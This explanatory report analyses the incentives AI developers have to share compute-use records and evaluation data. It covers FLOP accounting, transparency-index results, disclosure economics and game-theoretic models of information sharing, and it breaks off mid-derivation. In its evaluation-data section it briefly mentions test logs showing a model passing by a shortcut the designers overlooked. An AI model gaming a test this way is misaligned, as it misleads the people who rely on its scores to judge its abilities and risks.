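# Incentives for AI developers to share compute-use records and evaluation data

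## What the records contain and who could receive them

AI developers, the companies that build systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, keep two kinds of records about their models: the computing power a model used, and its results on tests of its abilities and dangers. The company mostly decides who else may see them. Regulators want these records to judge risk, researchers want them to check the company's claims, and a competitor could use them to catch up. A developer's willingness to share therefore depends on which record it would hand over and to whom.

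A compute-use record is a developer's account of the operations, chips, hours and energy used on a model, and of how the computation was split between training, experiments and serving users. Evaluation data consists of the items and methods used to test a model, the resulting logs and scores, and the developer's interpretation of them. The stakes are highest for frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current capability.

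### The compute-use record

A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train it, a developer feeds it text in small pieces called tokens and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. The computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals.

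Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, describe two ways of counting these operations. One starts from the design of the model. To process a token, the network performs about two operations per parameter. Working out how each parameter should then change costs about twice as much, another four. Hence:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

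Some models activate only part of the network for each token, and for these the formula counts only the active parameters. The formula is crude but gives good estimates. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8×10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06×10^25 FLOP from a detailed calculation that allows for long training texts.

The other way starts from the machines:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

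Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second. In language-model training, chips usually reach only 20% to 60% of their peak speed, a share called utilisation, because they wait for data and for each other.

A hypothetical developer trains a model with 4×10^11 (400 billion) active parameters on 2×10^13 (20 trillion) tokens. The estimated training compute is six times the product of these two numbers, or 4.8×10^25 FLOP. If the developer uses 10,000 chips that each peak at 10^15 FLOP per second and run at 40% utilisation, the chips together perform 4×10^18 FLOP per second, and training would take about 139 days.

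The two counts agree here only because of how the example is set up. Across 23 real models, Erben and colleagues found that the two counts differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Such counts are estimates, and the European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, accepts an error of 30%. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, call computing power easy to measure, report and verify, which is fair compared with most things one might want to know about a model.

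The choice of method also affects how much a developer reveals. The first formula needs the size of the model and of its training data, which developers tend to guard. Erben and colleagues judge that chip numbers and utilisation are usually less sensitive. The total alone reveals none of these inputs, but anyone who has two of the three quantities in the first formula can work out the third. For example, a rival that knew the total of 4.8×10^25 and the number of parameters could calculate the number of tokens.

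Reinforcement learning follows this first phase. The model attempts tasks such as mathematics or programming problems, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful behaviour more likely. The hypothetical developer uses 6×10^25 FLOP for this phase, more than for the first, which brings the total to 1.08×10^26 FLOP.

The computation used in reinforcement learning is easy to undercount. Suppose a model generates ten attempts at each task, all the same length, and the developer trains on one of them. Generating a token takes two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six. For each token in the attempt used for training, the developer therefore uses 20 operations per parameter to generate the ten attempts and 6 to train on one, for a total of 26. A developer who counted only the tokens used for training would report 6. When a developer generates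 training data and keeps it private, the European Commission also counts the computation used to generate discarded samples. If the developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts.

Reinforcement learning's share of training can be larger when measured in chip time than in operations. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed lower utilisation for reinforcement learning than for the first phase because so much of the work is generating text. If the hypothetical developer's utilisation falls to 20% during reinforcement learning, that phase takes 83 million chip-hours against 33 million for the first phase, or 71% of the chip time for 56% of the operations.

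Both phases belong to the final training run, which produces the model a company releases. Most spending on research computation goes to trial runs at various scales, generating training data, and models that the company never releases. Denain and Wu estimated that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computation in 2024. They put the share at 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two Chinese developers that published their accounts when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. These estimates have wide error bars. They also measure shares in dollars, which overstates the operations used in experiments because trial runs leave chips idle more often. Even so, a developer with similar habits would spend roughly four to ten times as much on research computation in total as on its final run.

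A developer that reports only the total for its final run has disclosed a small part of its compute-use record. Both the Commission and Erben and colleagues leave failed experiments out of the training compute count. They differ on synthetic data, which is text generated by models to train other models. The Commission counts the compute used to generate it unless the data is publicly accessible, while Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute for any data that a developer could reuse for other models. These choices can determine whether a model crosses a legal compute threshold.

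Once a model is on the market, its developer needs chips to answer users' requests as well as for research and training. Anthropic gave a rare view of this split in October 2026, when it filed for a share listing. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), the company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year, including $2.38 billion on serving customers. The outlet estimated that at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and internal use. Anthropic runs its computing as one shared pool and did not disclose how it decides the split. Research can take a much larger share. The research organisation Epoch AI counted $183 million of research computation at Z.ai in the first half of 2025, compared with $9 million for serving users. Investors can learn a good deal from such figures, but not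 how many operations any one model took.

The last items in the record are hardware and energy. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) notes that AI21 Labs disclosed a training run of 6×10^23 FLOP that used 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours. At the same efficiency, the first phase of the hypothetical model, with 80 times as much computation, would use 46 to 61 million kilowatt-hours. Energy use is roughly proportional to chip-hours, so a developer that publishes one reveals much about the other.

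Most of these records would be inexpensive to compile. Erben and colleagues point out that every major developer already tracks its computation carefully because so much money is at stake, although a regulator would probably want more formal records. They also advise regulators to accept averages, because logs for each chip would be unwieldy and some piece of hardware fails about every half hour in a cluster of 100,000 chips.

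Other companies hold parts of the record too. Cloud providers own virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. A provider knows roughly how many chips a customer rents and for how long. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell computing power to Anthropic, resell its models and also compete with it, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reported from the company's prospectus.

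### Evaluation data

The hypothetical developer also has private test sets for biology and cyber attacks, and its own model's results on them. In the biology set, the model might have to explain why a laboratory procedure failed and how to fix it. In the cyber set, it might have to find and exploit weaknesses deliberately built into computer systems. Evaluation data from such tests comes in five layers, and a developer can share any of them without the rest.

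The items are the questions, the answer keys and the target systems. They are the layer that publication can spoil, through what researchers call contamination. If a later model is trained on them, it may score well because it has seen the answers, and the score then overstates its ability.

Methods cover how the tester runs the items: the instructions, the tools the model may use, the time limit, the number of attempts, the grading rules, and whether the model's safeguards are on. They can affect the results as much as the model does. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of breaking into a given system on any one attempt. With ten independent attempts, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Two testers could therefore correctly report 10% and 65% for the same model and item if one allowed a single attempt and the other allowed ten.

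Logs hold everything the model wrote and did during the test. A reader can tell whether the model failed because the task was too hard, because it refused, or because the test itself broke. Sometimes the reader also finds that the model succeeded by taking a shortcut the test's designers had overlooked.

Evaluation scores summarize the detailed results in a few numbers. The developer then interprets those numbers, judging, for example, that the model would give a novice no serious help with a dangerous pathogen. Much of the disagreement about safety is over these interpretations, since two experts can accept the same score and still differ about the danger.

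Wan and colleagues found that developers share scores far more readily than the material needed to check them. The arithmetic above shows why a score is hard to use without its method.

Evaluation data and compute-use records each give some information about the other. Epoch AI has used public evaluation scores to estimate the training compute of models whose developers did not disclose it. On models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and Epoch AI did not apply the technique to models that reason at length before they answer. A developer that publishes scores therefore reveals a little about its compute. A compute-use record would give some idea of how much testing a developer did, but only if it covered more than training compute, because the Commission's guidelines do not count computation spent on testing as training compute.

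### Four recipients

The public means anyone with an internet connection, including customers, journalists and academics. Rivals are other developers. Outside evaluators are organisations that test a model independently of its developer, often under a confidentiality agreement. Governments include regulators, such as the EU's AI Office, and public bodies that run their own tests.

| Recipient | Use of a compute-use record | Use of evaluation data |
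|---|---|---|
| Public | Compare developers' scale, spending and energy use | Decide how far to trust a model; repeat a test, given its items and methods |
| Rivals | See which work absorbed the budget; skip some of the experiments | Learn which abilities are within reach; copy methods; train on the items |
| Outside evaluators | See how much effort went into testing; look for scores that fit badly with the model's compute | Rerun tests; search the logs for errors and shortcuts |
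| Governments | Establish whether a legal duty applies; look for undeclared training | Judge whether a model is dangerous enough to act on; compare developers |

Whatever a developer gives to the public it also gives to its rivals. That is the main reason for considering narrower channels.

It is unclear how much a rival would gain from the compute column. Denain and Wu reason that a company behind the frontier can learn from the leaders what works, skip much of the costly experimentation and put more of its budget into final runs. MiniMax's higher share fits this explanation, but Z.ai's share, which is close to OpenAI's, does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question. The risk comes from the detailed breakdown, since a rival could learn little from a single total about which experiments worked. A government, however, often needs only that total to decide whether a threshold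 applies.

Outside evaluators, by contrast, need test items, methods and logs, because they can do little with a compute total or a headline score.

### Rival goods, public goods and free riders

Economists classify goods by whether they are rival and whether they are excludable. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less of it for others, as eating a sandwich does. A good is excludable if its owner can keep people from using it, as a cinema does by requiring tickets.

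Economists use these two properties to sort goods into four classes. A sandwich in a shop is rival and excludable, so it is a private good. A film in a half-empty cinema is excludable but not rival, because one more viewer takes nothing from the others, so it is a club good. Fish in the open sea are rival, but it is hard to stop people from catching them, so they are a common-pool resource. Street lighting is neither rival nor excludable, so it is a public good.

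A chip is a private good because it cannot do two companies' work at full speed at once and its owner can keep others from using it. Sastry and colleagues contrast hardware with data, algorithms and trained models, which they describe as non-rivalrous and easy to share. A record of how a company used its chips is also non-rivalrous, since copying it leaves the original intact. Whether it is excludable depends on the developer. While a few companies share the record in confidence, it works like a club good. Once it is on a public web page, it is a public good and the developer cannot take it back.

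An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision. For example, passers-by enjoy the flowers in a front garden but pay nothing for them, so the gardener may plant fewer than people on the street would like. Free riding means benefiting from what others contribute without contributing, as when a flatmate enjoys a clean kitchen but never washes up.

If the hypothetical developer publishes its method for testing cyber abilities, other developers get a better test, and people their models might have harmed are a little safer. The developer does the work of writing up the method but receives only part of the benefit. A rival can adopt the method and avoid that work by publishing nothing of its own.

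## Estimating what one developer gains and loses by publishing

Free riding gives developers a reason to publish too little, but withholding information can also hurt them. Buyers, investors and regulators notice when a company withholds a figure, and they may assume it is bad.

### When silence counts as bad news

Suppose every developer has taken the same audited test of how reliable its model is. Scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and buyers pay in proportion to the score they expect. Each developer knows its own score and decides whether to publish it. If nobody publishes, buyers expect a score of 50 from every model, so every developer above 50 does better by publishing. Once those developers publish, buyers know that the remaining scores lie between 0 and 50, and expect 25. Developers between 25 and 50 then want to publish too, which lowers the expected score for the rest to 12.5.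 This continues until only a developer with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by publishing.

Economists call this process unravelling. *Essays on Disclosure*, a survey by Verrecchia (2001), traces it to work that includes 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. For unravelling to be complete, outsiders must know that the firm has the information and agree on what would be good news. They must also be able to trust a published figure, perhaps because an auditor has checked it or because a false figure would bring a lawsuit. Publishing must also cost the firm nothing.

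In a paper of 1983 Verrecchia dropped the last condition. A firm may suffer a proprietary cost, which is the loss it bears because rivals or other outsiders can use what it discloses. Let publishing cost every developer c points. A developer whose score T is exactly on the borderline gets T − c if it publishes. If it stays silent, buyers treat it as the average of everyone below the borderline, which is T/2. The borderline is where the two are equal:

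T − c = T/2, so T = 2c

If c is 30, only developers with scores above 60 publish. The other 60% stay silent, and buyers expect a score of 30 from them. A developer with a 58 stays silent even though its score is almost twice what buyers expect, because publishing would leave it with only 28 after the cost. If c is 50 or more, no developer gains by publishing, since even one with a perfect score would be left with at most 50, which it would get by staying silent.

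The developers in this example would be better off if they could all promise never to publish. Buyers' expectations average 50 whether or not anyone publishes, so the 40% who publish each give up 30 points only to raise expectations for some developers and lower them for others. Smith makes this point about firms in general in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, but adds that society may still gain if outsiders can use the information.

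Smith also mentions a common criticism of the 1983 argument, that it assumes the cost is the same for every firm. In AI, the developer with the best methods probably has the most to lose from copying. Suppose instead that publishing costs each developer a fixed share of its score. Unravelling then continues until every developer publishes if the share is below half, but nobody publishes if it is above half. A modest change in how easily rivals can copy could therefore cause a whole industry to stop publishing.

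The proprietary cost may also fall over time. Zhu points out in *Verrecchia (1983)*, a set of slides on the paper, that the borderline falls with this cost. If c drops from 30 to 10 as a model ages, the borderline drops from 60 to 20. A developer that refuses to state the compute behind this year's model might have little reason to hide it two years later.

Firms withhold even information that rivals could not use. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, used forecasts of annual earnings as his example and explained the silence by the fact that outsiders may not know whether a firm has anything to disclose. Suppose that a quarter of developers never took the reliability test and cannot prove it, and that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Developers who took the test will then publish only if they scored above about 33. Half of the silent developers never took the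 test, and buyers would expect an average score of 50 from them. The other half scored 17 on average. Buyers cannot tell the two groups apart, so they expect 33 from any silent developer, and a developer that scored 10 benefits from staying silent.

In Dye's case, the score below which developers withhold their results is always lower than the average score. Therefore, only developers with below-average results can benefit from outsiders' doubt about whether a result exists. A proprietary cost can lead developers with good results to withhold them as well.

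### Reading a compute figure

Dye's explanation hardly applies to compute-use records. Erben and colleagues point out that every major developer tracks its computation closely, so outsiders know that the records exist. Smith concludes that, in general, when managers clearly have the information, disclosure costs are the more likely reason for their silence.

Outsiders also do not agree on whether a high compute total is good news. The hypothetical developer trained its model with 1.08×10^26 FLOP. If people knew nothing else, they would take this as a sign that the model was capable. But if a rival's model did equally well on public tests with half as much computation, the same total would make the developer look wasteful. A low total can likewise mean a weak model or an efficient company. Unravelling stalls when outsiders cannot tell which totals are bad news, because they then have no clear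 reason to hold a developer's silence against it.

Customers can try a model and compare prices, so the compute total is of little use to them, though a very large customer might use it to estimate the developer's costs and bargain for a discount. Investors want to know what training costs and whether the money is well spent. Recruits may like the prospect of working with many chips. A developer well below a legal compute threshold could avoid some questions from regulators by publishing, but a developer just above the threshold would draw more of them.

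Copyright suits discourage openness about training data, as Wan and colleagues observe, and Anthropic settled one of them for $1.5 billion. They are a weaker reason to withhold a compute total, which can at most help someone estimate how much text the developer used. An author suing the company would need to prove whose text it used, and a compute total does not show that.

The remaining risk is copying, which is the reason developers usually give for not publishing. Google told Wan and colleagues that a FLOP count, together with the number of parameters, the architecture and a summary of the training data, could give competitors an idea of its approach and help attackers reverse-engineer its models. Competitors can estimate a model's size from its training compute and the size of its corpus. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed 6×10^23 FLOP of training compute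 and a corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens. If the company trained on the corpus once, the formula from the first section implies a model of about 83 billion parameters.

But Google doesn't publish the size of its flagship model or of its training data, so the compute total alone would reveal neither. Google's argument is a good reason to withhold the full set of figures, but a much weaker reason to withhold only the total.

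Anthropic's explanation is harder to assess. For 27 of the index's 100 items, it gave the same sentence, which called the information proprietary and cited competitive advantage and intellectual property. Some of those items would surely help a rival, but others might only be embarrassing, and an outsider cannot tell which, because a company with an unflattering number would use the same words. Managers in other industries are also wary of specifics. Smith cites a 2021 study by Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina, who found that managers on calls with investors sometimes refuse questions about amounts, locations and times, and attributed this to reluctance to reveal proprietary information.

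The best-known refusal to disclose in AI came in OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which left out the training compute, model size, hardware and training method. OpenAI cited the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models. Two years later, it disclosed none of the index's compute items for its o3 model. It had named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but did not name one in 2025. Because the partnership was already well known, the omission looks more like a blanket policy than a judgement about each item.

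More recently, investors have obtained figures that researchers could not, such as the company-wide spending that Anthropic, Z.ai and MiniMax disclosed for their share listings. A company that wants to sell shares has a strong reason to disclose its costs, and securities law largely requires it to.

### What outsiders can work out for themselves

Keeping a record secret is worth less to a developer if others can estimate what it contains. Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's training compute at about 2×10^25 FLOP, without any figure from OpenAI. Developers that publish some of their records make such estimates much easier.

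Meta reported that pre-training its Llama 4 models took 7.38 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At the usual 20% to 60% utilisation, that comes to between 5×10^24 and 1.6×10^25 FLOP. Meta also stated a maximum power of 700 watts per chip, which implies about 5.2 million kilowatt-hours for the chips alone. For open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, outsiders can also estimate compute from the parameter count and the size of the training data. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all disclosed the size of their training data but not their compute totals, and multiplying that size in tokens by the parameter count and by six gives a rough total.

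If a rival can already estimate a developer's total compute use to within a factor of two or three, the exact number is probably of little use to it. Publishing the total then does the developer less competitive harm, but it also brings less benefit, since investors and journalists who have a fair estimate have less need for the developer's own figure. The harm from publishing the breakdown between experiments and final runs is not reduced, because nobody outside the company can calculate that breakdown from public figures.

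Estimates are poorest in the cases where people most want them. Wan and colleagues found that developers disclosed the least about computation for the models that Epoch AI believes used the most. The leading developers may disclose less because they have the most to lose from copying, or simply because they have larger legal teams.

### Reading a danger test

Publishing evaluation data brings a different mix of gains and losses, which depends on what the test measures. Suppose the hypothetical developer's model breaks into 60 of the 100 systems in its private cyber test. This result advertises the model to a security firm that wants to find holes in its own network. A bank that wants an assistant for its staff may be uneasy, unless the developer also publishes evidence that its safeguards block most attempts at misuse. A regulator may ask for stronger safeguards before release. Investors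 may like the model's ability but dislike the legal risk. Some recruits will think better of a company that is honest about unflattering results.

The risk of being sued matters much more here. If a criminal later uses the model to rob someone, the victim's lawyers can cite the published score as proof that the company knew what its model could do. Wan and colleagues suggest that this fear of liability helps explain why companies say less about their models' risks than about their abilities.

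The developer can at least calculate how much added legal risk would outweigh the gain from publishing. Suppose that publishing would reassure enough buyers to bring in $20 million of profit, and that losing a lawsuit would cost $1 billion. Publishing is worthwhile if it raises the chance of losing such a suit by less than two percentage points. Nobody can estimate that chance so precisely, so a cautious lawyer can easily advise against publishing. Publishing might even reduce the chance of losing, if a court treated the score as a fair warning to users.

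Publishing only a headline score carries less risk of copying, because rivals learn roughly what is possible but not how to do it. Methods and logs reveal more, and releasing the test items could make them less useful for future evaluations.

Dye's explanation applies especially well to danger tests. When a developer publishes no biology result, it may have run the test and disliked the answer, or it may never have run one. Buyers who cannot tell which will lower their opinion of the company, but by less than if they knew it was hiding a poor result. If the developer confirmed that it had run the test but gave no score, it would lose much of this protection, because buyers would then take its silence about the result as bad news. A developer with poor results therefore has some reason to keep even the list of its tests private. Worse, a developer that expects a poor result has some reason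 not to run the test.

Companies often publish poor results, even though these arguments imply that they should withhold them, because they assume that managers care only about how outsiders value the firm today. Smith cites work by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, who found that theories of voluntary disclosure could not account for how often firms issue bad-news forecasts. He suggests that managers may want a reputation for candour, or may fear a lawsuit if bad news comes out late. Both reasons apply to a developer that expects to release a new model every few months and to face the same customers and regulators each time.

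### What developers actually publish

The most systematic evidence comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other American universities compile. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that others can build on. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues examined 13 companies' flagship models as of May 2025. They scored each company on 100 indicators, giving one point for each indicator on which it disclosed enough. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then contest their scores.

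Nine of the indicators concern compute. They cover the number of operations in the final training run, the number including experiments, the duration of training, the hardware, the company that provided it, energy use, carbon emissions, water use, and how the developer divides its computing among teams.

| Company | Total, of 100 | Compute indicators met, of 9 | Published risk results at release | Released code and prompts for ability tests |
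|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| Writer | 72 | 9 | No | No |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | 46 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Google | 41 | 1 | No | No |
| Amazon | 39 | 1 | No | No |
| OpenAI | 35 | 0 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 4 | No | No |
| Meta | 31 | 2 | No | No |
| Alibaba | 26 | 1 | No | No |
| Mistral | 18 | 0 | No | No |
| Midjourney | 14 | 0 | No | No |
| xAI | 14 | 1 | No | No |

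The paper gives two different totals for both Anthropic and Meta. Those in the table are the ones that fit its average of 40.69.

Only IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, disclosed the number of operations in their final training runs. The only compute item that most companies disclosed was the name of their compute provider, and many of them were their own provider. These low scores may still slightly overstate how much the companies disclosed, because a company that lacked a figure could earn the point by saying so and naming whoever had it.

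All of the 13 companies except Midjourney, which makes an image generator, published scores on tests of ability. The conditions for unravelling do roughly hold for these scores, because buyers agree that higher is better and developers lose almost nothing by publishing them. A language-model developer that published no scores at all would look as if it were hiding poor ones.

The pressure is weaker when buyers have to ask harder questions. Only two companies released the code and prompts needed to repeat their capability tests, and only IBM did so for its risk tests. No company adequately disclosed its train-test overlap, a measure of contamination that shows how much of the test data also appears in the training data. A developer with little overlap should want to publicize it, but perhaps buyers don't ask, or checking takes too much work or would draw attention to training data that the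 company prefers not to discuss.

Nearly everything favours publishing for IBM, whose score of 95 is the highest in the index's history. IBM advertises its models to businesses as trustworthy, so openness is part of the product. It also has less to lose. The company put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, with $4 million for processing data and $2 million each for searching for good training settings, the final pre-training run, and later training. Rivals can learn how IBM divides its budget from these figures, but a frontier developer has little reason to copy a $10 million model.

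The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged more than double the score of the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues reason that a company building a product on someone else's model takes on the model's risks and so demands more information. But Amazon, one of the four, met only one compute indicator, the same number as Google. Business customers do not seem to be enough to make a developer disclose its compute use when it also competes with Google and OpenAI, although one company is weak evidence.

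### Whether developers have become more secretive

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Some of that drop reflects a real decline in openness, but the two editions also measured different things. The researchers kept only nine of the old indicators unchanged, added 55 new ones, and raised the standard for several others. In 2024 all the companies wrote their own reports, while in 2025 the researchers had to write six of the 13 from public documents. This tends to lower scores because a company can reveal information that nobody else could find.

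The set of companies also changed. Scores for the nine companies in both years' indexes fell by an average of only five or six points, based on the changes that Wan and colleagues and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) report for each company. Much of the rest of the fall in the overall average comes from the four companies new to the index, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which averaged 21.5.

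The average of five or six points combines very different changes. IBM rose by 31 points and Writer by 16, while Meta fell by 29 and Mistral, the French developer, by 37. Because the indicators changed, it is safer to look for cases where a company stopped disclosing the same piece of information, and there are several. AI21 Labs disclosed training compute, energy and carbon emissions in 2024, but none of these for its 2025 flagship. It had previously listed 768 Nvidia chips and 2,048 Google ones, but now reported only about 1,500 processors, split roughly 60:40. For environmental information, it referred readers to its cloud providers' sustainability programmes. AI21 did not retract the old figures, but it declined to produce new ones, which it was free to do because the disclosure was voluntary.

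Companies also became less willing to take part. Stanford CRFM reports that 74% of those it approached in 2024 agreed to write a report, compared with 30% in 2025. One company that refused said this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies that sell to businesses, although IBM also sells to businesses and took part. Asking did lead participants to disclose more: in the 2024 round, they released new information on 16.6 indicators on average, and several disclosed their FLOP and hardware for the first time. A public ranking increases the gain from publishing, but only for companies that care about their position in it.

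Wan and colleagues suspect that the biggest companies want to avoid a very low rank in the index but see no reward for a high one. They infer this from the scores of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the five companies in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. All five have middling scores, between 31 and 46.

This is plausible, but the scores can be explained without it. The members did worse than other companies on data, compute and other inputs, and slightly better on what happens after release. Large companies have the staff to write usage and privacy policies, which earn points without weakening their competitive position, and they guard their methods. Together, these tendencies would produce a middling total even if nobody at the company had looked at the ranking.

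Other details make it less likely that companies deliberately aimed for middling scores. Among the six companies that have appeared every year, Meta and OpenAI scored highest in 2023 and lowest in 2025, which would be strange if they were trying to protect their rank. Amazon and Google finished two points apart but differed on 18 of the 100 indicators, so they reached similar totals through different choices. The researchers considered whether the Forum coordinates its members' disclosures and knew of no evidence that it does. Microsoft, the sixth member, declined to take part.

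A company that publishes whatever is easy to release and withholds whatever is useful to rivals would get much the same scores. That explanation is simpler, and it also accounts for the compute column, where the five members together met four of a possible 45 indicators.

### Publishing the best of many scores

So far the choice has been whether to publish a single figure. A developer with a hundred test results can publish only the good ones, which is more attractive. This is a harder version of Dye's problem, because outsiders do not know how many other results exist.

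*The Leaderboard Illusion*, an April 2025 paper by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, describes such a case on Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The site's operator turns the votes into a ranking, and developers advertise their places in it. The researchers found that a few large companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. Wan and colleagues cite this paper when they warn that leaderboards are often flawed.

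The operator, LMArena, disputed the conclusion. It replied that any developer could submit models before release, and that the ranking was not unfair just because one company chose to test more versions than another. It also objected to a simulation in the paper, arguing that the top-scoring version may simply be the best one.

Both sides have a point. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions, and chance moves each measured score up or down by about 10 points (one standard deviation). On average, the highest score will be about 15 points too high, or about 20 points with 27 versions. If the versions differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is genuine, as LMArena argued. Fresh votes after release would gradually remove the part due to luck. They would not help if the developer had used the private rounds to learn what Arena voters like, since a model can please voters without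 being better at anything else.

Private testing greatly benefits a developer acting alone, because it can publicize its highest score without having to explain the low ones. Picking the best of several versions makes that score partly a matter of luck, and a buyer could correct for most of the luck if the developer also published how many versions it had tried. That number would take no effort to compile and would reveal almost nothing about how the model works, but publishing it would make the developer's score look worse next to those of rivals that did not.

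## Predicting how rivals will respond

When a developer shares a record, its rivals may set different prices, build more data centres, spend less time on safety, or share something in return. Economists have modelled such responses since the 1980s, and their predictions depend mainly on what the firms compete over and what the information is about.

### Quantity or price, demand or cost

In the basic model, two firms sell similar products. Each decides in advance whether to share its private information, and neither can lie. Once the information arrives, each firm chooses either how much to sell (Cournot competition) or what price to charge (Bertrand competition).

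Suppose that firms A and B compete in quantity, and that only A knows how strong demand is. The market price is D minus the total quantity sold. D is 90 in a weak market and 150 in a strong one, the two are equally likely, and production costs nothing. If A reveals D, each firm sells D/3, and A earns 900 or 2,500, which averages 1,700. If A stays silent, B sells 40 units in either market. A then sells 25 or 55 and earns 625 or 3,025, which averages 1,825. A earns more on average by staying silent because B does not expand in the strong market.

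Now suppose that both firms know demand but only A knows its own production cost. The price is 110 minus the total quantity, B's cost is 20 per unit, and A's is equally likely to be 10 or 30. If A hides its cost, B sells 30 units, and A earns 1,225 when its cost is low and 625 when it is high, an average of 925. If A reveals its cost, B sells about 27 units when A's cost is low and 33 when it is high. A's average profit rises to 944 because B sells less when A's cost is low, which is when A sells the most.

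Both answers reverse when A and B compete on price. If B learns that demand is strong, it raises its price, which helps A. If B learns that A's cost is low, it expects A to charge a low price and cuts its own, which hurts A when A has the most sales to lose.

| | The information concerns demand, which both firms face | The information concerns the firm's own cost |
|---|---|---|
| Firms compete in quantity | Conceal | Share |
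| Firms compete in price | Share | Conceal |

Vives (1984), in *Duopoly Information Equilibrium*, derived the results in the demand column for two firms and showed that they reverse if the firms' products are complements, like printers and ink. Gal-Or (1985), in *Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, also found that firms competing in quantity keep demand information to themselves, even when they can choose to reveal only part of it. Gal-Or (1986), in *Information Transmission*, derived the results in the cost column. Li (1985), in *Cournot oligopoly with information sharing*, confirmed the top row for larger numbers of firms.

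Raith (1993), in *A general model of information sharing in oligopoly*, explained most of these results with a few principles. According to Currarini and Feri's summary in *Information sharing in oligopoly*, a firm gains when rivals understand its profits better. When rivals understand their own profits better, the firm gains under price competition but loses under quantity competition. As an exception, Vives (2006) notes in *Information Sharing* that firms competing on price do better to hide their costs.

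A compute-use record mostly concerns the developer's own costs, so it belongs in the right-hand column. The row depends on how far ahead one looks. Vives gives the example of petrol stations, which compete in price from day to day but in location and capacity over the years. AI developers can change their prices in a day but take much longer to build a data centre. Under the theory, a developer therefore does better to share a record that influences how much capacity rivals build, and to withhold one that influences the prices they set next week.

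This supports openness less than it seems to, because these models assume that B cannot use what it learns about A's costs to lower its own. A compute total roughly fits that assumption, but a breakdown of research computation does not, because B could use it to skip experiments. B would therefore learn something about its own profits from the breakdown, which gives A a reason to conceal it under quantity competition.

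Evaluation data can also concern either one developer or all of them. A headline score describes one developer's model, while a finding that a certain way of prompting makes many models give dangerous advice is relevant to every developer, much as the strength of demand is.

A firm that would reveal nothing on its own might still join an exchange in which each member gives in order to receive. For information that concerns everyone, Currarini and Feri report that pooling it among n firms is profitable if

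similarity of products < 2 / (n + 1)

where 0 means unrelated products and 1 means identical ones. The limit is two-thirds for two firms and one-third for five. General-purpose chatbots are probably too alike for five frontier developers to meet it.

Two firms may still gain from exchanging information privately when the whole industry would not gain from sharing it. Currarini and Feri show that this can happen even when the firms sell identical products, if they tend to make the same errors. Each partner then learns something about what outsiders believe without the outsiders learning anything.

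### Exchanging test results again and again

These models cover one round of competition, but developers release new AI systems every few months and could exchange test results each time. Suppose that in each round, a developer gains 5 from receiving the other's test results and loses 2 by giving away its own. The table lists developer A's payoff first.

| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
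| A shares | 3, 3 | −2, 5 |
| A withholds | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

In a single round, each developer does better by withholding, whatever the other does. So both withhold and get nothing, although each would have got 3 if both had shared.

If the exchange continues, each can threaten to stop sharing for good the first time the other withholds. Let d be the discount factor, the value today of one point in the next round. A developer that always shares gets 3 + 3d + 3d² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − d). One that withholds gets 5 now and nothing afterwards. Sharing is at least as good if

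3/(1 − d) ≥ 5, so d ≥ 0.4

The threshold is the lowest discount factor, or weight on next quarter's profit relative to this quarter's, at which two developers can sustain an exchange. It equals the cost of giving divided by the value of receiving. A threshold of 0.4 is low, since companies rarely value next quarter's profit at less than half of this quarter's. But a high discount factor does not guarantee an exchange, because neither developer gains by going first if it expects the other not to share.

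The threat works only if a developer can tell when its partner has cheated. B might hand over worthless results or leave out the alarming ones. Suppose A catches this with probability p in each round, and B collects 5 per round until it does. Sharing then lasts only if

d ≥ 2/(2 + 3p)

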